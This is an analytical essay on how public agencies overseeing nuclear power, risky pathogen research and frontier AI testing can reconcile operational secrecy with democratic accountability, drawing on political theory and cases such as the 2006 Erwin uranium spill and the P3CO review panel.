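# Democratic accountability and secrecy in agencies that oversee dangerous technology

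## What the secrecy dilemma is

A safety agency is a public body that tests, licenses, inspects or monitors a technology able to cause great harm. Examples include nuclear regulators and, more recently, government institutes that test AI models before the public can use them. These agencies learn things that others could use to cause harm, such as where a power station is poorly guarded or which laboratory stores a pathogen badly. They therefore practise operational secrecy, which means withholding what they know or do because disclosure would undermine their work or cause harm. For example, an inspectorate keeps the dates of its surprise visits secret so that sites cannot hide violations beforehand.

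An agency that oversees dangerous technology acts in the public's name and spends public money, so in a democracy the public has a claim to judge it. Most of the thinking about how to reconcile that claim with secrecy comes from political theorists and lawyers who had spies and wars in mind. Much of it applies to dangerous technology too, but a safety agency differs in that it also makes rules that domestic companies and laboratories have to follow.

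### Accountability and legitimacy

Accountability is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A description of any particular case must specify who answers, to whom, for what, and what happens if the answer is bad. The head of a nuclear regulator is accountable if she must explain a missed defect to a parliamentary committee that can have her dismissed. If she only publishes an annual report that nobody has the power to question her about, she is open but not accountable.

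Theorists often treat citizens as principals, people who delegate a task, and officials as their agents. The model fits badly in that officials also rule citizens, and their rules cover what citizens may find out, as the political scientists Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes pointed out (cited in Mokrosinska 2018, *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*). For example, a citizen who wants a government file has to request it under a law that officials wrote.

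Legitimacy can mean an agency's right to be obeyed (the normative sense) or people's belief that it has that right (the perceived sense). On the normative question, Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, asks whether citizens have a moral obligation to obey or respect their government's decisions. An agency could run sound tests under a proper statute and still be widely distrusted because nobody can see the tests. Another could be widely trusted while quietly approving whatever the industry submitted. Opinion surveys measure people's belief in an agency's legitimacy, but they cannot alone show whether that belief is deserved.

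### Thompson's dilemma

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the problem its standard form in *Democratic Secrecy*, a 1999 essay reprinted in 2004. His premise is that citizens can hold leaders to account for a policy only if they know about it. Some policies, however, "could not be carried out as effectively or at all" if officials made them public. Citizens might well agree to these policies if asked, but nobody can ask them, because a description full enough for them to judge a policy would also defeat it. A democracy therefore seems unable to have both the policy and accountability for it.

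Thompson argues that both demands are democratic. Citizens want to judge what officials do, but they also want officials to carry out effectively what citizens have asked for, so calling for "more democracy" does not resolve the conflict. Chinen gives the example of the American codebreakers who were reading Japan's diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Publishing the intercepts would have helped Americans judge the danger of war, but Japan would then have changed its codes and the intercepts would have ended. A democracy might reasonably accept a worse-informed decision now in return for better-informed ones later. Chinen notes the risk that officials will defer disclosure indefinitely.

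Governments often answer that the secrecy was necessary. The writer Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the concealment of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, on the grounds that a democracy's most basic business is to survive. Mokrosinska returned to this argument in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the Blog of the APA. She grants that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but asks whether necessity gives officials the authority to use it. A rule that lets secrecy override accountability once a threat passes some threshold would weaken over time, because every unforeseen threat is a reason to reconsider the threshold. In her view, secrecy defended as necessary can at best be vindicated, meaning that the community has no reason to regret it afterwards. That is little help in drafting a statute, which has to grant authority in advance.

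Thompson's own answer separates the secret from the decision to keep it. Officials can conceal the details of a policy (the first-order matter) while the public debates whether to allow concealment, of what kind and for how long (the second-order matter). He set out the conditions for this in an earlier book with Amy Gutmann. Officials may hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that they are hiding something, and citizens must be able to debate the policy beforehand and inspect the details afterwards.

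Suppose a nuclear regulator stages mock attacks to test the guards at power stations. A legislature can publicly debate whether to hold these exercises, how often to hold them, who should see the results and when to release old results, without revealing the date of the next exercise or the weak points in a station's security.

This idea requires a real debate, whereas an older one that goes back to Kant requires only that a policy could survive publicity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Kant's test applies to the maxim behind an action, so the action itself can stay hidden. Officials would apply such a test to themselves, and those convinced they are right will nearly always find that the policy passes.

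Thompson conceded that second-order debate does not cover everything. Sometimes the controversial part of a policy is specific to one case, officials cannot reveal it without ruining the policy, and its effects are irreversible. Sometimes even a general discussion would reveal the secret. Trusted representatives can then review the matter in private, or the public can debate it in very general terms, but Thompson thought that neither usually provides adequate accountability. For a safety agency, these exceptions may include some of its most serious decisions.

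### Deep and shallow secrets

Second-order debate is possible only if people know that a secret exists. Photographs of abused detainees are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency is withholding them, and a deep secret if nobody outside the agency has any idea they exist. The example comes from *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), which took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's work on private law and adapted it to governments.

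Pozen's main change was to replace the two categories with a scale. A secret gets shallower as more people know of its existence, as more kinds of people know, as they know more about it, and as they learn of it sooner. The kinds of people can matter more than the number. In his example, a few CIA and White House officials plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If they tell several Justice Department lawyers, the group is only slightly larger, but it now includes people whose job is to enforce the law that forbids the killing, and who may object or take the matter to others. If the public learns of the plot just after the assassination, Pozen still counts the secret as deep, because nobody outside the group had the chance to influence the plan.

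Public rules about secrecy make individual secrets shallower, though unevenly. Americans know that their government employs undercover agents and hides their names, and published classification rules give fair notice of this. During the Second World War, they also knew that the government kept military plans secret, but this gave them no real notice that it was conducting radiation experiments on human subjects. A rule such as "The agency may withhold sensitive information" is so broad that an agency could use it to hide almost anything, including things that the people who accepted the rule believed they had forbidden.

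The case against deep secrets, whose existence is itself hidden, is stronger than the case against secrecy in general. People can sue for a file, ask a legislator about it, or guess at its contents and raise the alarm only if they know it exists. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) observes that the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, helps little against deep secrets for this reason. Mokrosinska adds an argument about authority. When officials mark a document "classified", they tell citizens to keep away from it, and citizens can obey. When officials hide the restriction too, they give citizens no instruction and so cannot claim their obedience.

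Depth is only one measure of how harmful a secret is. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct, and Pozen himself accepts that some deep secrets are harmless. If a safety agency lists every withheld report in a public register, the public knows the reports exist, but they may still record something disgraceful, so somebody has to read them.

### Sagar's objection

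That somebody is usually a cleared overseer, meaning a legislator, inspector, board member or judge whom the law allows to see the secrets to check the agency. The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that this solves the problem. He explained why in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) and extended the argument in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013).

Sagar argues that every disclosure decision requires judging how much harm publication would do. The public cannot judge this without seeing the secret, so the executive does. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. The same problem affects Thompson's proposal, because explaining why something must be secret can reveal part of it, and the executive also decides when an explanation would reveal too much. Sagar's example was the American intelligence budget. For half a century, governments had refused to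 give even a general figure, arguing that disclosing one number would lead to arguments about what it contained.

Giving a committee access to the secrets creates practical problems, which Sagar thinks can be fixed. One is that overseers see only what the executive shows them. After the press revealed a programme of warrantless wiretapping, Senator Ron Wyden remarked, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Sagar's deeper worry applies even if the committee sees everything. Legislators on an ordinary committee behave well partly because any member can tell voters what is happening, but a secret committee cannot allow this if it is to keep the secrets. It must settle disagreements by some rule, such as a majority vote. A majority from the governing party may then collude with the executive, while a majority from the other side may use the secrets as a weapon. Citizens who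 feared abuse by the agency now have to fear abuse by the committee, and even if some committees do the job well, citizens "will not know if and when this is the case".

Sagar argues that an independent regulator of secrecy would not resolve the dilemma, since it too would make contestable judgements in secret. Disclosure after the fact would not resolve it either, because somebody must decide when a secret has become harmless. For example, President George W. Bush issued an order that let a sitting president withhold the papers of past presidents, shortly before Ronald Reagan's were due for release. Sagar concludes that democracies in practice depend on leaks. He is unhappy with this conclusion because the public can verify an anonymous leaker no better than it can verify a committee.

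### How far the replies succeed

Mokrosinska answers the part of the problem that concerns consent. People accept that a law binds them even when they have never read it or think it mistaken, because they have authorized a power to decide within limits rather than each decision. If so, they can also authorize decisions whose details they will not see, provided they know the limits and know that the secrets exist. This seems right, but it leaves open who checks that officials stayed within the limits. For that she relies on overseers, with adjustments. She would put opposition members on the oversight committee; in Germany, the majority and minority parties take turns chairing it. Following the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser, she would also let a small committee vote to pass a matter on to a different group. That answers Sagar's argument about exposure quite directly, since the committee now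 has an audience, though only of people with security clearance. Nobody checks the last group in the sequence, but a conspiracy would need more people, from more parties, at each stage.

Another reply is that secret overseers do leave public evidence of their work. Aftergood (2014), in a review of *Secrets and Leaks*, points to an American panel that hears appeals against classification. Between 1996 and 2012 it completely overturned the agencies' decisions in 27 per cent of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41 per cent. Sagar had argued that reviewers inside the executive would have little incentive to favour openness, but these figures suggest otherwise. They also show that outsiders can learn something about a reviewer without seeing any secrets, since a panel that never disagreed with the agencies would have had a very different record. However, the figures cover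 only the cases that reached the panel, and they don't show whether it was right to uphold the remaining decisions. Aftergood also notes that Congress eventually forced disclosure of the intelligence budget, so the example Sagar relied on in 2007 is out of date.

Sagar himself may supply the most useful reply for a safety agency. He allows that an independent regulator suits domestic matters better, because there the public has enough information to assess whether the regulator is disinterested. His objection is therefore strongest where only the executive has the facts. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) similarly argues that outsiders can challenge the decisions of AI companies only if they can organize, if power is divided, and if they have sources of information that the company does not control. Safety agencies vary a great deal by that standard.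 People living near a reactor, its workers and university engineers all know things that the regulator did not tell them. When an agency tests an AI model that nobody outside the developer has used, few people have such independent knowledge, and Sagar's objection applies with nearly full force.

None of these replies deals with a secret that no overseer knows exists, or with a committee failure that leaves no evidence. Sagar would rely on leakers to expose both.

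### Why published law is a special case

Secret law means unpublished rules or legal interpretations that bind people or guide officials. It deserves separate treatment because the usual trade-off between openness and effectiveness mostly disappears. A surveillance plan works better if its target is unaware of it, but a rule meant to change how a laboratory behaves cannot work unless the laboratory knows the rule. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Mokrosinska quotes, wrote that "what cannot communicate with people cannot have authority over them". Woods (2018) similarly concludes in *The Transparency Tax* that governments can be fully open about legal obligations while avoiding most of the drawbacks that openness has elsewhere.

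Rules addressed only to officials are an exception. Raz and H. L. A. Hart both accepted that such rules can be valid law when ordinary citizens do not know them, so long as the officials do. An agency's unpublished instructions to its inspectors could therefore still be law. But validity is not enough, because outsiders also need the rules to judge the agency. If the grounds for refusing a licence are secret, neither a rejected applicant nor a journalist can tell whether the agency kept to them. The United States was slow to publish even its rules for classifying documents, which Thompson reported had been secret until recently.

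Pozen doubts that secret laws are often very deep secrets, since the people who enforce them must at least know what they say. That may help a legislator who is looking for such laws, but it does little for the people bound by them. He notes that in Stalin's Soviet Union everyone knew that certain acts could lead to a labour camp, though the state had not codified which ones. The secret was very shallow, and the vagueness helped frighten people into compliance.

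A safety agency finds it hard to decide what to keep secret when information falls between a rule and its details, as the pass mark in a safety test does. Developers may build to a published mark and no further, but they cannot know what the law requires if the agency withholds it. A sensible default is to publish what regulated parties must do and, where necessary, keep secret how the agency will check.

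Someone who designs a safety agency, or has to decide whether one deserves trust, then faces these questions, in roughly this order:

1. What must stay secret, from whom, and for how long?
2. Which legislators may see the secrets, and what can they do about what they learn?
3. What should independent boards, inspectors and judges check?
4. What can the agency tell everybody else?
5. How can it prove that it followed rules whose application the public cannot see?
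6. How should it respond when the press, the courts or protesters force the issue?
7. How will anyone find out whether the public accepts the result?

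## Deciding what must be secret, from whom and for how long

An inspector's report on a nuclear fuel plant might include details of a leak, the rule the company broke, the guards' patrol route, a chemical process the company developed, and the name of the worker who reported the leak. A terrorist could use the patrol route, a competitor the process, and an angry manager the worker's name. Nobody could do much harm by knowing which rule the company broke. If the agency makes the whole report secret, it also hides the leak and the broken rule.

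An agency does better to decide what to keep secret one piece of information at a time than by whole document or site. For each piece, it has to compare the harm from disclosure with the harm from secrecy, work out who could see the information safely, and say when the reason for withholding it will lapse. Agencies that skip this work tend to overclassify, which means keeping information secret without a good enough reason, whatever label they use. They have incentives to do so, because officials may lose their jobs for releasing something dangerous but rarely face consequences for withholding something harmless. Stamping a whole document secret also takes less time than blacking out its sensitive lines. The American appeals panel that Aftergood described often found, in the cases that reached it, that agencies had kept too much secret.

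### Details that would help an attacker

Secrecy is easiest to justify for information that someone could use directly to cause harm, such as guard positions, an unrepaired flaw in a laboratory's locks, or a method for making a virus spread more easily. An agency cannot take such a detail back once it is out. But secrecy also prevents neighbours from pressing a company to fix a weakness, because they have never heard of it. Cleared overseers and the site's emergency services can see these details. A weakness no longer needs to be secret once the company repairs it, but a floor plan stays useful to attackers for as long as the building stands, and a method for enhancing a virus may never become safe to publish. In the meantime, the agency can publish totals, like those in the yearly summary of American nuclear security inspections that beSpacific reported.

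Officials can stretch this category too far, to cover everything about a sensitive place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did so with Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes reactor fuel for the Navy and also dilutes weapons-grade uranium for use in commercial reactors. In May 2004 the Energy Department's Office of Naval Reactors sent the NRC a classified letter objecting to documents that the NRC had put online about the Erwin plant and a similar one in Lynchburg, Virginia, run by BWX Technologies. That August the NRC began marking documents about Navy-related work at both plants "Official Use Only", a label for unclassified information that an agency does not want to release. It also removed more than 1,740 documents from its public archive.

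In *Update of Communication Plan for Withholding Information from the Public*, Pierson (2005) instructed NRC staff to put the label on inspection reports, meeting notices and emails, with exceptions for one commercial project and for activities outside the plants' high-security areas. Staff did not need to review most documents individually. The NRC preferred that members of the public destroy any copies they already had. The plan's justification was that a terrorist could combine facts that look harmless on their own.

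People often call this the mosaic argument, and it has some force. A delivery schedule, a floor plan and a staff rota might together show when a uranium store is poorly guarded. But almost any fact could be part of some mosaic, so officials could use the argument to withhold almost anything. An agency could limit this by requiring anyone who withholds a document to record which other facts an attacker could combine with it, and what the attacker could then do. The NRC instead applied the argument to nearly everything about two plants.

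### The Erwin spill

On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at Erwin. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007), workers preparing to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves for handling hazardous material, drained its filters and did not reseal the system tightly. At the next transfer, solution leaked into the glovebox and ran out through its drains onto the floor. An Associated Press story carried by CBS News, *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, reported that a supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway. Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before, but supervisors had assumed it was natural uranium from early tests of the process.

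The danger was a criticality accident, in which enough uranium collects in the right shape to start a chain reaction that gives off intense radiation. This could have happened in the glovebox or in an elevator pit in the floor. It did not, but the NRC judged that such an accident would probably have given at least one worker a dose high enough to cause acute illness or death.

The NRC sent an inspection team and carried out three readiness reviews before letting that part of the plant restart. The plant stayed closed for seven months, according to a New York Times story summarized in Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007). The NRC's chairman, Klein (2007), told Congress that state radiation officials had received the inspection report in June 2006 and that an inspector had talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the spill. But the public heard nothing for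 13 months, and neither did Congress, according to a letter from two senior Republicans on the House energy committee, Barton (2007) and Ed Whitfield.

Secrecy also kept people from using a legal right. In February 2007 the NRC issued an order that changed the plant's licence and gave anyone adversely affected 20 days to request a hearing. It stamped the order "Official Use Only", so those people could not find out that they had this right. When Congress asked whether the NRC had foreseen this in 2004, Klein replied that it "did not explicitly address these issues". The NRC had also marked the secrecy policy itself "Official Use Only". In Pozen's terms, the policy was a fairly but not completely deep secret, because staff had a prepared answer for anyone who asked why documents had disappeared.

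The spill became public because the law requires the NRC to tell Congress each year about significant safety events, and the commissioners took a special vote to name the plant in the report they issued in April 2007. The Associated Press revealed the marking policy in May, and in June the commissioners told staff to reconsider it. Letters from both parties in Congress followed in July. On 19 July the NRC (2007) released the February order, and then gave the public a new 20 days to request a hearing. It received six requests. On 31 August the commissioners overturned the policy. By then about 1,900 documents produced since the start of 2004 were unavailable to the public, according to a September news release from the NRC (2007). Staff were to black out sensitive passages in the inspection reports, enforcement actions and licence changes among these documents, release them, and treat future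 documents the same way. They expected the backlog to take until May 2008.

In both letters, members of Congress accepted that the NRC should withhold information that would weaken the plant's security, and hardly anyone in this dispute argued that it should publish everything. Commissioner Edward McGaffigan made the same distinction at a closed meeting that May, when he said that keeping security information from terrorists was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. The agency's remedy shows that staff could usually separate the two kinds of information, though this took some months of work that they could have done as they wrote each document. The NRC still withholds some information about Erwin, but now under published screening criteria, as NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions about Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (2023) explains.

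A new agency's statute could copy the part that worked by listing the kinds of accident the agency must report and setting a deadline, so that no internal marking policy could keep them secret for long. A yearly report is too slow. The people of Erwin needed to know about the spill while the plant was still closed, and telling them would not have required revealing anything about the guards.

### Test questions and trade secrets

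Some information, such as test questions, is harmless in itself but loses its value to the agency once the wrong people see it. If an agency publishes the questions it uses to test whether an AI model can help someone make a weapon, a developer can train the model to refuse exactly those questions. The model would then pass without being any safer. The same applies to the scenario for an emergency drill at a reactor.

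When test questions are secret, outsiders cannot find the bad ones. A question may have a wrong answer key, or it may test vocabulary instead of dangerous skill. Outside scientists can look for such faults if they promise confidentiality and do not work for a company that faces the test. The agency can publish a few sample questions at the start and the rest when it stops using them. Questions that contain dangerous knowledge are an exception, because they could help an attacker even after the agency retires them.

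Trade secrets are harder because the company, which has an interest in the answer, usually decides what to call secret. Disclosure can do real damage, since rivals may copy a process that took years to develop, and a company that cooperates voluntarily will share less next time. But a company can label an embarrassing test result "proprietary". One test is to ask whose ignorance makes the information valuable. A manufacturing method is valuable because competitors do not know it, whereas a safety failure may be "commercially sensitive" only because customers do not know about it, which is a reason to publish it. The agency's staff and its cleared overseers can see genuine trade secrets if they have no stake in a competitor. The protection should lapse when the company publishes the information itself or can no longer explain what a rival would gain from it.

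### Reviewers and their reasons

In the American system for reviewing risky virus research, officials withheld the names of the reviewers and the reasons for their decisions. Some scientists alter viruses to learn which changes would let the viruses spread among people. The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework. Under it, a panel inside the department reviewed proposals before the government funded them if the work might create or use an enhanced version of a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

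In 2018 the panel approved two projects on the H5N1 bird flu virus, at laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands. The public learned of this in February 2019, when the journal Science first reported it, according to KFF's summary, *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*. Officials soon published information about the projects but not the risk reviews, according to a later Science report quoted in UW-Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

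In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) made the critics' case that HHS should name its reviewers and publish its estimates of risk and benefit, along with any dissenting views, before it funds an experiment. They acknowledged that the government does not publish reviews of ordinary grant applications. But if reviewers choose the wrong ordinary project, the public loses only the benefit of a better one, whereas an accident with an enhanced virus could start an epidemic. White House guidance from 2017 had asked agencies to be as open as possible about funded projects of this kind. Inglesby and Lipsitch would let HHS withhold experimental details that could help a researcher's competitors, as long as the public could still follow the decision.

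Defenders made several arguments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded the work, argued in a statement (NIH 2019) that such experiments help scientists stay ahead of a virus that is evolving anyway. That is a reason to do the research, but not to keep the reviews secret. The government's biosecurity advisory board addressed the secrecy more directly. NSABB (2023) found that the closed process protected personal and proprietary information and helped reviewers speak openly, but it also concluded that public trust required more transparency. The most serious argument concerned safety. The review panel's chair, Chris Hassell, said that NIH staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in such research, as the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know reported.

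Threats are a good reason to keep a name off a website but a much weaker reason to keep it from an official auditor. HHS withheld the names even from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and had asked for them several times. HHS could also have described the reviewers without naming them. In 2023 the GAO recommended that HHS publish the panel's composition and expertise and explain how it applied its criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). Meanwhile, the NIH had started to publish the membership of the local committees that oversee biosafety at universities and other institutions, but the public still could not look up the members of the national panel that decided on the riskiest work.

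Security concerns do little to justify withholding the panel's reasons for approving experiments. Inglesby and Lipsitch pointed out that the NIH expects the researchers it funds to publish their results, so anyone would eventually be able to read about the experiments. A summary of why the panel thought them worth the risk would add little that an attacker could use. HHS had a better reason to withhold rejected proposals, because nobody will publish them and they may contain dangerous ideas. Even so, ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a web page from the HHS office that coordinated the panel, now gives the outcomes for all four projects the panel reviewed. The panel approved two with changes and found the riskiest parts of the other two unacceptable. The page therefore shows that the panel sometimes refused work, without disclosing what that work was.

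The GAO found the same practice elsewhere in HHS. The department's agencies report to the White House on the risks they find in certain pathogen research and the steps taken to reduce them, but they do not publish this information. Food and Drug Administration officials explained that nobody requires them to. Officials at two other HHS agencies told the GAO they would support publishing general figures, such as the number of proposals they rejected because of the risk.

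The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which replaced P3CO, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. A single independent body will review proposals that might fall under the ban. It must provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify who receives the names. Each year the body must report publicly on its recommendations, leaving out anything that might compromise national security, research safety, business secrets or personal information.

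This goes further than P3CO did, though it falls well short of what Inglesby and Lipsitch asked for. The policy does not require the body to publish its reasons or any dissents, and an annual report may appear months after an experiment has begun. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) mostly worried instead that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to that article, the policy was to take effect in mid-November 2026. ASPR has announced that a federally funded research centre will run the review body and that more details will follow.

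### Deliberations

Many agencies claim, as the advisory board does, that closed meetings help people speak openly, and economists have tested a version of this claim. The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US Federal Reserve. Staff had long taped its meetings to help them write the minutes, but members generally believed that nobody kept a verbatim record. In the autumn of 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve disclosed that it had kept transcripts, and it soon agreed to publish them after a delay of about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they knew the public would one day read it.

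Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) made this comparison in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, using meetings from Alan Greenspan's time as chairman (1987 to 2006). A simple before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable because the economy and the committee's membership also changed, so they measured how the behaviour of newer members changed after 1993 relative to that of longer-serving colleagues, a method known as difference-in-differences. They reasoned that publicity should matter most to newer members, who still had reputations to make.

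To measure behaviour, they counted members' statements and questions. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of a speech belongs to each group. They used the model to estimate how many subjects a member covered, how much the member talked about data, and how closely the member's choice of subjects resembled Greenspan's. They looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting: a review of the economy, for which members can prepare remarks, and a debate about where to set interest rates.

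Publicity had opposite effects in the two parts. In the review of the economy, newer members covered more subjects and used more data, which suggests that they prepared better. In the policy debate, they spoke less often, kept to a narrower range of subjects and sounded more like the chairman. To see which effect mattered more, the study tracked whether colleagues later talked about the subjects that a member had raised. Newer members became more influential by this measure after 1993, so the study concluded that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity.

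The study cannot show whether the committee set better interest rates as a result, since a member can be influential and wrong. A safety agency may also have more to lose from conformity. If a young economist keeps quiet about a quarter-point rate change, the committee can correct the mistake at its next meeting, but a safety agency may have no such chance if a young engineer keeps quiet about a crack in a pressure vessel.

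The agency could try to encourage preparation without encouraging conformity. Each reviewer could write an assessment before the meeting, when nobody yet knows the chair's view. The agency could publish its reasons and any dissents with the decision and, several years later, release the full record of who said what. Courts and cleared overseers may need that record sooner, because without it they cannot tell whether managers overruled the technical staff.

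### Criteria and legal authority

The case against secret law also applies to an agency's decision criteria, including its pass marks. If a criterion contains a dangerous detail, such as the exact step in making a pathogen that an AI model must not be able to explain, the agency can publish the criterion and leave out that detail.

Legal authority rarely contains anything an attacker could use, but officials can still end up hiding it, as the Erwin policy shows. Klein gave Congress five reasons for marking the policy "Official Use Only", including that it referred to a classified request and described which collections of documents the NRC would remove. Those reasons justified blacking out some passages, but not hiding the rule that staff would withhold most documents about two plants, which people needed to know in order to object. A US lawsuit over records the government has withheld about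 its framework for testing AI models now raises similar questions.

### A schedule for an AI testing agency

Suppose a country sets up an agency to test frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, before the public can use them. Its disclosure rules might look like those below, though the time limits are judgements and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Information | Harm from disclosure | Harm from secrecy | Who can see it | When the reason lapses |
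|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack details**, such as a trick that makes a model give weapons advice | Anyone can copy the trick | Other developers leave the same flaw in their models | Testers, cleared overseers, and any developer whose model has the flaw | When developers have fixed the flaw; perhaps never for the weapons advice |
| **Test questions** | Developers train models to pass | Outsiders cannot find faulty questions | Testers, and independent scientists who promise confidentiality | When the agency retires the question, unless it contains dangerous knowledge |
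| **Trade secrets**, such as training methods | Rivals copy them, and developers cooperate less | Developers hide bad results behind the label | Testers and cleared overseers with no stake in a rival | When the developer publishes them, or cannot justify secrecy at a review every two years |
| **Deliberations** | Staff keep their doubts to themselves | Nobody can tell whether managers overruled the testers | Cleared overseers, and courts when a case requires it | On the day of the decision for reasons and dissents; after about five years for the full record |
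| **Names of reviewers** | Threats and lobbying | Conflicts of interest stay hidden | The public by default; if there is a credible threat, auditors get the names and the public gets expertise and interests | When the threat has passed |
| **Names of participants**, such as employees who report problems | Employers retaliate, and others stay silent | Outsiders cannot judge how reliable a report is | The few staff who check the report, and an inspector | When the person consents |
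| **Decision criteria** | Developers aim for the mark and no higher | Developers cannot comply, and nobody can check for favouritism | Everyone, apart from dangerous details | At once for the criterion; as for attack details for anything left out |
| **Legal authority** | Almost none | Nobody can challenge it | Everyone | There is no reason to begin with |

A single test report on a model would contain several of these kinds of information. The testers could put the result and the criteria in one part and the dangerous details in an annex, so that nobody has to separate them years later. Whoever withholds a part should record which row of the table applies and when the reason for secrecy expires. After that date, the agency would release the information unless an official, ideally one whom it would not embarrass, renewed the secrecy in writing.

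The table has no row for accidents and failed tests, because the fact that something went wrong is not a reason for secrecy. Deciding when to disclose it can still be difficult. Suppose the agency finds that a model on sale to the public will explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen if asked in a certain way. If the agency announces this immediately, people will start looking for the phrasing. If it waits for the developer to fix the model, people will go on using a product that the agency knows to be dangerous, and the developer will have little reason to hurry. Software security researchers face the same problem, and often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish it. An AI testing agency could also set a deadline, tell its cleared overseers about the flaw on the first day, and publish the failure when the deadline arrives, leaving out the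 phrasing if the model still responds to it.

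## Giving legislators access to the secrets

Elected legislators have a strong claim to read what an agency keeps from everyone else. Voters can remove them, and they can act on what they learn because they write the agency's statute and set its budget. Sagar feared that a committee working in secret would either collude with the executive or use the secrets as a weapon. Congress has had such committees since 1946 and the British Parliament since 1994. Both fears have sometimes come true, but more often the committees have lacked time, knowledge, staff or independence.

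### What legislators can compel

| Lever | What it compels | How an agency can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cleared committee** | Officials show secrets to selected legislators | Bury members in paper, or bar them from bringing staff |
| **Duty to inform** | Officials report important matters without waiting for a question | Decide that a matter is too minor to report, or tell only a few leaders |
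| **Budget** | The agency justifies its spending, usually every year | Appeal to a different committee that controls the money |
| **Confirmation vote** | A nominee answers questions, and often makes promises, before taking office | Leave an acting head in place |
| **Subpoena** | A named person testifies or hands over documents, or faces punishment | Claim a legal privilege, and count on the government's prosecutors not to bring a case |
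| **Mandated report** | The agency reports on set subjects by set dates | Report late or vaguely, or put everything important in a secret annex |
| **Expiring law** | The agency wins a new vote or loses a power | Wait for the deadline, then warn that any delay will endanger the public |

A letter from a legislator, like those that members of Congress have sent about AI testing, compels nothing by itself.

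The duty to inform legislators matters most when they don't know a secret exists, because a committee cannot subpoena a document it has never heard of. Officials still have some choice over how they inform the committee. Good Authority reported that in August 2020 John Ratcliffe, the US director of national intelligence, announced that intelligence agencies would cut back their briefings to Congress on election security. Members would instead get written reports, which don't let them question officials as they can in a briefing.

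When an agency's power expires on a fixed date, supporters of that power must assemble a majority to keep it, whereas normally opponents must assemble one to stop it. But legislators can't vote well on renewal unless they know how the power is being used. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations. The government secretly interpreted it as allowing the collection of nearly all Americans' phone records.

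Before the section came up for renewal in 2011, the administration wrote a classified description of the programme for members of Congress, but the House intelligence committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. Senator Wyden warned that the public would be stunned to learn how the government interpreted the law, but he could not disclose the interpretation. Congress renewed the section for four years. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden leaked a court order that revealed the collection of data under the programme, and Congress banned the collection at the next renewal deadline, in 2015.

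A legislature that sets expiry dates on an agency's powers should let every member who will vote on renewing a power read an account of how the agency has used it. The legislature also needs to be able to refuse renewal. Few members will risk a lapse that would close the whole agency, so an expiry date works better on a single power, such as the power to withhold failed test results.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

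McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that legislators spend little time supervising agencies because they rely on "fire alarms". They give citizens, companies and interest groups the means to inspect an agency's decisions, complain and sue, and legislators then respond to the complaints. Scholars had previously regarded the little time spent on supervision as neglect. In the alternative, a "police patrol", legislators examine samples of an agency's work on their own initiative, looking for violations. Legislators prefer alarms because patrols use up time on decisions that bother nobody, whereas complaints lead them to violations that their supporters care about and let them take credit for the remedy.

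Fire-alarm oversight depends on people who can see a problem and report it. Patients and doctors can report a harmful drug, but hardly anyone outside the agency and the developer can report that an AI model failed a secret test. An article in War on the Rocks notes that watchdog groups, journalists, lobbyists and private citizens support the work of other congressional committees far more than that of the intelligence committees, which do most of their oversight in secret. Legislators must also decide which reports to believe. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) reworked the fire-alarm theory in *Learning from Oversight* to ask when legislators can learn from such reports. Learning from a complaint is hardest when legislators cannot compare it with anything public.

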